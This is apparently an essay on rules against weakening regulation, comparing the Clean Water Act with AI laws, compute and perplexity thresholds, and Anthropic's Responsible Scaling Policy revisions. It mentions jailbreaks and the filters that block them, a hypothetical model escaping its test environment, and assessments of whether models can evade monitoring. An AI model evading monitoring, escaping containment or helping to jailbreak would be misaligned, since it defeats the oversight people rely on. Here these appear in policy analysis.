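Section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act generally forbids a renewed discharge permit from setting weaker limits than the one it replaces. Factories and sewage plants need these permits to discharge waste into rivers and other waters, and each permit lasts at most five years.

The section covers two kinds of limit. The first protects the quality of a particular river. The second is based on a permit writer's professional judgment about what a plant can achieve, and is set before the Environmental Protection Agency has published a national guideline for that industry. If the agency later publishes a weaker guideline, the plant can't simply switch to it. An official's early judgment can therefore outlast a later, better-informed national rule, and early AI rules carry the same danger.

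For example, a permit writer might limit the zinc in a metal-plating plant's wastewater to 1 milligram per litre, and a later national guideline might set the limit at 1.3. The plant could ask for a weaker limit under several exceptions.

- It has made material and substantial alterations since it got the permit, and they justify a weaker limit. For example, it may have added a process whose waste is harder to treat.
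- New information has appeared that would have justified a weaker limit when the permit writer set the old one. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information.
- The permit writer made a technical mistake or misread the law. This exception covers limits based on professional judgment, but not those based on the condition of the river.
- Events outside the plant's control have made a weaker limit necessary, and no remedy is reasonably available.
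- The plant has installed the required equipment and run it properly, but still can't meet the limit. The new limit may then reflect what the plant actually achieves.

A plant can also qualify if it has obtained one of several variances under other sections of the Act, including one that considers what the owner can afford. Otherwise, high cost alone does not entitle a plant to relief.

Suppose the plating plant has run its equipment properly and can get zinc down only to 1.4 milligrams. The highest limit it can get is 1.3, the national guideline, because no exception allows a weaker one. It can't get even that if discharging at that level would make the river violate its water quality standard.

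Officials can also relax river-based limits under section 303(d)(4). If the river already meets its standard, a weaker limit must comply with the state's policy against letting clean water deteriorate. If the river doesn't meet its standard, officials can generally relax one plant's limit only if the revised limits for all the plants together will bring the river up to standard.

It is unclear how often officials use the exceptions. States issue most of the permits and explain their decisions case by case, and nobody appears to have published a national count. The law therefore shows that Congress could write a workable list of exceptions, but not that officials apply it well. They might be granting too many requests, or the exceptions might be so narrow that plants can rarely use them.

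### Applying the two laws to AI

A ban on weakening standards makes sense for appliances because a kilowatt-hour measures the same thing today as it did in 1987, and better technology usually makes an old standard cheaper to meet. A standard that was slightly too strict at first may be harmless ten years later. With AI, mistakes can grow over time, as happened with the invented country's compute threshold. At the rate assumed earlier, the computation needed for a dangerous model would fall to an eighth of its original level in the three years the Energy Department needs to revise a standard.

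Under a copy of the appliance ban, the invented country could not legally drop its useless biology tests. A copy of the water law would help, but its exception for new information applies only if that information would have justified a weaker rule at the start. The biology tests became useless later, so the exception would not cover them. The exception also excludes revised test methods, which would be a problem if the evidence against the biology tests came from a better test. Congress presumably wanted to stop plants from escaping a limit by changing how they measured their pollution, but in AI safety, researchers often discover through a new test that an old one has failed.

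The exception for altered facilities comes closer, if drafters treat a new generation of models as an alteration. But developers choose what to build, and they shouldn't get a weaker rule by making their models more dangerous. Federal water regulations offer a better starting point. For permit conditions outside section 402(o), they allow relaxation when the circumstances behind the old permit have materially and substantially changed. An AI version could require the country to show that the change has made the rule ineffective, not just inconvenient.

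Drafters should leave out the exception for equipment that falls short. It is reasonable for a plating plant, because a little extra zinc does limited harm and the national guideline still applies. But if a developer installs every recommended safeguard and still can't stop a model from getting out of its test environment, that failure is a reason not to run the model, and it would be absurd to lower the containment standard to whatever the developer can achieve. The exception for events beyond a party's control also needs a limit, because every government in an AI race could say that its rivals' actions are beyond its control.

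The water law can allow its exceptions partly because inspectors can take samples from the river. If officials wrongly relax a limit, the samples may reveal the damage, and officials can tighten the limit when the permit expires. AI regulators have no equivalent measurement. Incident reports and tests of released models would give reviewers some warning, but a model that is dangerous only in rare circumstances could pass through several rounds of review before anyone noticed that the country had relaxed the wrong rule.

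## AI laws revised soon after they were passed

Congress banned the weakening of appliance standards and water permits almost forty years ago. The best-known AI laws date from 2024 and 2025, and they allow later lawmakers to weaken them. By December 2026, lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado had already weakened theirs. Those decisions, and a Californian compute threshold that is quickly becoming outdated, give some early evidence about how AI rules go wrong and how hard they are to change. They can't show what a no-backsliding rule would have preserved, because none of these governments had one.

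### The EU postpones its main duties

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. These systems include stand-alone software, such as tools that help choose job applicants or assess borrowers, and AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices. Providers have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical records and show that a system complies before they sell it.

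These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and gave systems built into products an extra year, until 2 August 2028. This was the first substantive amendment of the Act, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU also amended its main AI law quickly, in a little over eight months. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. By comparison, the US Energy Department typically needs three years to revise one appliance standard.

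The official reasons for the delay mostly concern missing preparations. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that translate the Act's general duties into requirements engineers can check. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Without a standard, the provider has to interpret the law itself and risk the regulator disagreeing. National authorities and assessment procedures were also late. Lawmakers concluded that compliance had become a heavier burden than they had expected, and that keeping the old date would raise costs too much. They also maintained that the changes would not reduce the Act's intended level of protection.

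The high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody could know whether they would prevent discrimination or accidents, and none of this is evidence that they were a mistake. Officials had learned something useful about their own readiness, which was that the timetable was unrealistic, but nothing about the rules' effects.

The sixteen-month delay will also exempt more systems from the duties, perhaps for as long as anyone uses them. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally doesn't have to comply unless its provider significantly changes the design. The amendment clarifies that this exemption covers later copies of the same model. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the program unchanged after the duties begin in December.

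Critics attacked the revision for opposite reasons. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, called the Commission's original package, which also covered data protection, a major rollback of digital protections. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complained that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

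Both criticisms can be right, because people will wait longer for the promised protection and companies will then face largely the same duties. The delay would be easier to defend if the EU had used it to try out some of the duties. Its lawmakers asked the Commission to have guidance and standards ready in time, which should make the duties easier to follow but won't show whether they work.

### Which changes a ratchet would have blocked

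Lawmakers also tightened the Act to close a gap that became obvious once "nudification" apps spread. They banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if its system foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by setting out to make such material. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026.

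Several smaller changes weakened the Act's requirements. For example, the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now have to take measures that support such knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, "Nothing already in force was rolled back". That is true of the postponed duties, but it seems to conflict with the change to the training duty, which already applied and is now weaker.

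Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether a product's AI counts as high-risk. Software that only improves convenience or performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger people. Lawmakers also cut the information that providers must register when they decide that a system on the Act's list isn't high-risk.

Whether a no-backsliding rule would have allowed these changes depends on what the rule protects.

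| Change | Lawful if the rule protects each measure? | Lawful if the rule protects the level of protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for high-risk duties | No | Doubtful, unless the duties could not have worked without standards |
| Looser staff-training duty | No | Only if the stricter duty had brought no extra safety |
| Narrower "safety component" | No | Yes, if the excluded systems endanger nobody |
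| Shorter registration entries | No | Probably |
| Ban on sexual deepfake systems | Yes | Yes |

A country in the EU's position might also argue that the new bans make up for the delay. If reviewers compare whole packages, a country can offset the removal of an unpopular protection by adding a popular one, and there is no common unit for checking whether the two are equal. Comparing rule by rule would prevent this, but it would also rule out sensible exchanges. An AI agreement would have to specify which comparison applies. The amendment itself allows one controlled kind of exchange, in which other EU product laws can replace some of the Act's duties if they protect people equally well.

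The answers in the table also assume that the ratchet protects a rule from the day lawmakers adopt it. An American appeals court interpreted the appliance ban roughly this way when it protected an air-conditioner standard that manufacturers did not yet have to meet. If the ratchet instead starts when a rule first applies, the EU's postponement would have been lawful, and opponents of any new rule would know to attack it before its start date.

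Locking a rule when it is adopted leaves no time for a trial period, while locking it later leaves it unprotected when companies are lobbying hardest. One compromise would let governments postpone a rule only once but revise it freely during its first year or two of operation.

### Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26

Under the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable.

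California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must report critical safety incidents and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

The two laws differ in who can change the figure. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold itself when algorithms or hardware improve, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. In California, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend updates, but only the legislature can adopt them. Neither procedure is a ratchet, because officials in both places can propose raising the figure as well as lowering it.

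Just before California's first review was due, Anthropic supplied evidence that the threshold of 10^26 operations is already too high. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than that. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these included models that set new performance records.

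On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers later training as well as the initial stage. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding 10^26. So the Californian threshold may still catch the most powerful systems, but a regulator who relied on it alone would miss models that were at the frontier when they came out.

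Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic is not a neutral source, and it has loosened some of its own safety commitments, but McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

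David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the threshold, and warned that the threshold would impose costs on smaller developers. In October he had criticised a draft federal bill from Anthropic with the same threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

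The figures Anthropic published after Sacks made these remarks weaken his case. If some leading models use 10^27 operations and others fewer than 10^26, no single compute threshold cleanly separates frontier models from the rest. A revenue test, like the one in SB 53, would protect small developers better than a high compute threshold does, but it would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

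Lowering the threshold tenfold may not help for long. If the requirement halves every year, as assumed for the invented country, the cut would last a little over three years. If it falls by three-quarters every year, the cut would last about twenty months. backslashN described a larger problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored data centres might soon be big enough to train dangerous models.

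A ratchet would let a country lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 but not raise it again. If 10^25 turned out to cover hundreds of harmless models, the country could not go back even to 3 × 10^25. Officials who knew this might leave the threshold at 10^26 while they gathered more evidence. A rule against weakening regulation can therefore discourage a country from tightening it, much as such a rule discouraged generous first contributions in the laboratory.

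### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are, so lower scores are better. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that typically gives it a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10.

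Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly emerge as prediction improves. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural, as is usual. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his plan at length. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. They would then set another limit.

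A perplexity threshold would fix one weakness of compute thresholds. A better algorithm can bring a model under a compute threshold, but it doesn't change the perplexity at which a limit would apply. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone for this reason.

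Comparing companies is difficult, however, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 16. One splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits it into four tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 2, so its perplexity is 2. They predict the word equally well, but the second looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Measuring uncertainty per character of a common text would help, though companies would still have to agree on the text and let somebody check the results.

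A harder problem is that developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve its reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the pretraining measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3. Anthropic tested the models in somewhat different configurations, so small gaps may mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large.

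Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could create its own safety problems.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. Pachocki himself concedes four problems: results are hard to compare between companies, they don't point to any particular danger, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game the measure. For example, a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, and so stay within the limit, without losing much of its ability.

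Anthropic would rather combine several assessments of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems it does. Independent evaluators would get access to companies' internal processes. This comes closer to measuring danger but requires far more judgement than reading a number.

If a country put a perplexity limit into a ratcheted pledge and the rule protected the number, the country could not move to Pachocki's second limit even after reaching the agreed milestone, because that limit permits a lower perplexity and therefore a more capable model. The country could avoid this by writing the milestone into the original pledge, so that changing the limit after reaching it counts as compliance. If the rule protected the choice of measure, the country would be stuck with one that its proposer regards as incomplete, and would need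 some way to replace it.

### Colorado's first AI law never took effect

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It would have required developers and organisations using the systems to take reasonable care to prevent the systems from discriminating. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill despite "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026), and attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session.

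Colorado's 2024 AI law was due to take effect in February 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to 30 June. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in federal court, and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, announced that he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was on the way, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that repealed and replaced the law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that a bipartisan committee had recommended the changes.

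The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It retains duties to disclose AI use and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that companies must tell people when they use AI in decisions about employment, health care or housing. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

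Colorado's 2024 law may have been an early mistake that the state was lucky to be able to undo. A general duty of care can leave a small company unsure what it has to do, and the annual assessments might have produced a lot of paperwork without doing much for fairness. But since the law never operated, nobody measured its costs or its effect on discrimination. The committee had forecasts and complaints, which can be sound, but the legislature was also under heavy pressure from Washington and the industry. The public record doesn't show whether legislators revised the law because they had learned of flaws or because they gave in to that pressure.

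If Colorado had been under a ratchet with a justified-retrogression procedure from the day Polis signed the first bill, the state would have needed evidence that the duty of care was useless or harmful before weakening it. With no experience of the law, the state would probably have failed to provide that evidence. The duty would have remained law, under an attorney general who had promised not to enforce it. But Polis had reservations about the 2024 bill, and he might have vetoed it if he had known that nobody could ever soften it. A ratchet could therefore have either preserved Colorado's duty of care or prevented it from existing, and there is no way to tell which from the record.

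### Wait for evidence, or regulate to get it

The Lawfare essay *How Not to Embarrass the Future* and Anton Leicht's *A Moving Target* argue for waiting, because lawmakers who regulate a fast-changing technology early are likely to write rules for a version of it that soon disappears. Companies and officials then organise themselves around those rules, and a clumsy first law can use up the political support that a better one would need later.

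Events in 2026 support the first part of this argument better than the second. California's threshold began to miss important models within a year of taking effect. But early AI rules have not been hard to undo. Companies wanted relief from the EU's duties and Colorado's duty of care, and the EU postponed its duties in eight months while Colorado abandoned its own before anyone had to comply. The 10^26 threshold, which needs tightening, was still in place in December 2026, and a prominent critic was fighting the lower figure. The deepfake ban shows that lawmakers can also tighten rules quickly when the harm is visible and few respectable companies will defend the practice. These few cases tentatively suggest that rules are hard to change mainly for people without much influence.

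Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against waiting to regulate AI in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They say that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can itself delay the evidence, because AI companies control much of the information about their systems. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more research to postpone regulation. Casper and his co-authors therefore want early rules that help governments find and study risks, such as duties to document models and report incidents.

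The two-period example from earlier makes the disagreement more precise. Trying a rule with a 30 percent chance of being right was worth 1.8, given a benefit of 10, a harm of 6, and later governments that drop only wrong rules. If the country would learn whether the rule is right even without trying it, waiting is better. It can then adopt the rule in the second period only if the rule is right, which is worth 3. If the country can't learn this without a trial, waiting is worth nothing. Trying the rule is better whenever the chance of learning the truth by waiting is below 60 percent.

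If a rule has a 70 percent chance of being right, trying it now is worth 12.2 and waiting is worth at most 7, so the country should act even if good evidence is certain to arrive later. A doubtful rule, with a 30 percent chance of being right, isn't worth trying if the country would learn nothing from it, because it loses 1.2 on average even if the country drops it after one period. These figures assume free repeal, and under a strict ratchet the doubtful rule isn't worth trying.

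So the case for acting early is strongest for rules that produce information and that governments can later drop. The European delay means regulators will wait another sixteen months for their first real evidence about stand-alone high-risk systems, a drawback missing from the official reasons for the delay. Colorado's government will never learn what effect its duty of care would have had, although the new records may help it find out where discrimination occurs.

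The news about compute thresholds also supports Casper and his co-authors. AI companies usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures would have some downside for the company. Until Anthropic volunteered them, outsiders could only estimate how many of its models fell below California's threshold, and they had generally guessed too high. If companies had been required to report training computation confidentially, starting well below the level at which any other duty applies, officials could have seen the threshold failing as it happened.

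## Anthropic's loosening of its own safety commitments

The EU and Colorado revised their AI laws before the laws' main duties took effect. Anthropic, by contrast, had worked under its own safety policy for almost two and a half years when it dropped the policy's best-known promise in February 2026. Its staff could therefore draw on experience, and have explained in unusual detail what they think they got wrong. They also stood to gain from the change, because the promise could have forced the company to stop training new models.

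### The 2023 policy and its escape clause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI.

Under the policy, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to have a matching set of safeguards in place once a model reached a given capability level. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because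 it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards weren't ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

An escape clause in a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions. In version 1, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 relaxed this condition, allowing Anthropic to reduce its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Like the escape clauses that economists recommend for trade agreements, this one placed a burden on the party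 using it. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), apparently the latest version, shows how often the company has revised the policy.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Looser or tighter? |
|---|---|---|---|
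| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less frequent and less prescriptive testing, wider escape clause, new threshold for models that speed up AI research | Mostly looser |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes, no more duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
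| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No promise to pause, new public goals and risk reports | Mixed |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research, reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trustees may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
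| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Fewer employees see the fully unredacted risk reports, but Anthropic must disclose each redaction to the public | Mixed |

Some of the early changes look like ordinary regulatory learning. The first version required tests every three months. Anthropic found that this made its teams rush, so it extended the interval to six months. In 2024 the company also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

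Version 2.2 is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that weapons makers were more likely to get an unguarded model by bypassing its filters than by having an employee steal the weights. That is plausible, but the company narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to apply it.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. It also moved the most demanding future safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop theft by governments, into a list of "industry-wide recommendations" that Anthropic will promote but doesn't commit to following alone. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy has no such threshold. Williams and Freund point out that it also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list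 of risks without explanation.

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards that were already operating. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for anonymous complaints, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

The main additions are two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable, and the company reports on whether it meets them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Risk Reports also cover models that only staff can use, if these models pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information.

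Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. They are worth setting out, because an international agreement might use similar ones.

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
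- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two promises do not cover the most likely situation, a close race in which some rivals are careless or nobody can tell how careful they are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. The third promise works only if another developer improves first. If every developer promised only to match the others, they could all keep their promises without ever improving.

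### Karnofsky's account of what went wrong

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped the evaluators at METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He argues that the company made the change because it had learned from flaws in the design, not because the danger had suddenly risen or governments had newly disappointed it. In his view, the policies were supposed to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks, and a voluntary pause was never a central aim.

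Karnofsky's best example of success is protection against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Strong filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons needed work from many parts of Anthropic. Engineers had to build them into products and keep them fast, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have reached the same standard without a public requirement that everyone knew the leadership supported. But he isn't sure this goal deserved so much effort.

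Karnofsky is more doubtful about security. The policy pushed staff to concentrate on preventing theft of model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's network, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model. He considers these limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop a skilled colleague with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard that the company could probably have met without the new controls.

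The future requirements were a bigger problem. People generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to include protection against attackers backed by governments, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. His view has some support from the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest level of security "is currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, such a distant target didn't motivate anyone. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

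It also affected how Anthropic judged its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have required the company to slow down or stop. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable call, but outsiders have little way to check.

Of his complaints, this one matters most for a no-backsliding rule. A useless test wastes money, but people can still find out that it is useless. A rule that punishes a developer for reporting danger damages the evidence anyone would need to correct the rule. This doesn't mean the threshold was too strict, because taking the judgement away from the company would also have reduced the pressure.

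### The grey zone

Karnofsky argues that some risks fall in a "grey zone", where nobody can show convincingly that they are low or that they are high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little biological risk. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and that longer laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are released before the results arrive. The invented country's biology tests failed in the same way, since only low scores were informative.

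An example with invented figures shows why this is a problem for a policy that includes a pause. Suppose a company must add safeguards or stop unless it can show that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10,000, and governments will act only if somebody shows that the chance is above 1 in 100. If the best studies put the chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20, the company has to stop, but no government will make its rivals stop.

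Under the escape clause in version 2, which was meant for roughly this situation, Anthropic would carry on but publicly admit the danger and press for regulation. Karnofsky thinks the public alarm would never have come, because the company would have had no persuasive evidence, and that other developers would have learned they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient without anyone minding. He doesn't think a pause would have worked better in the political climate of early 2026. It would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its competitors recruit staff and raise money.

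Williams and Freund see more value in a pause. They think it would have credibly signaled serious risk and might have moved others to act. Nobody has tried a pause, so the disagreement is over what one would achieve. That also depends on the political mood, which can change quickly. Nine months after Anthropic blamed an anti-regulatory climate for part of its difficulty, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington.

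Ambiguous evidence about the size of a danger is just as much a problem for a justified-retrogression procedure, because whoever bears the burden of proof loses while the ambiguity lasts. Drafters could instead ask for evidence about something easier to measure, such as whether a particular safeguard works.

### Objections from outside

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to be open about commitments it wasn't going to keep, but he still regards them as broken promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he collects evidence that people relied on them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. When a critic complained in an online discussion that it wasn't clear when Anthropic would pause under the policy, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger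 replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new version but accepts part of this criticism. He thinks much of the original text and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 showed poor judgement by making the commitments seem far more rigid than they turned out to be. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to face consequences for making promises it couldn't keep.

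Karnofsky dislikes an atmosphere that makes companies afraid to admit mistakes, and wants people to judge each revision on its merits. Mowshowitz replies that fear of public anger enforced the policy. Courts don't enforce voluntary commitments. If critics agreed never to hold a loosening against a company, people would have little reason to trust its next promise, which would also hurt the company when it wanted rivals to believe it.

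He also objects to how far the new policy goes beyond the old exception. Version 2 let Anthropic follow a careless rival across a dangerous threshold if its own contribution to the risk would be small, while version 3.0 lets it cross first. The promise about having a clear lead limits this, but a lead of a few weeks probably wouldn't count. And almost any developer could argue that stopping would leave the field to less careful developers, because there will nearly always be somebody less careful.

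Williams and Freund also worry about the example Anthropic sets. Many companies copied its framework, and some may now drop their own promises to pause without publishing anything like a Risk Report. The researchers add that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for strict regulation than it has.

Its record since then is mixed. In October 2026, safety advocates attacked a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted, claiming it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company agreed to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on using AI to build better AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

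Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, so they thought the world lost less than the headlines suggested. The company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly and published more. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress, and they would have liked more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety work. They think the revision's value will depend on what Anthropic and its competitors do next.

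### Learning or convenience?

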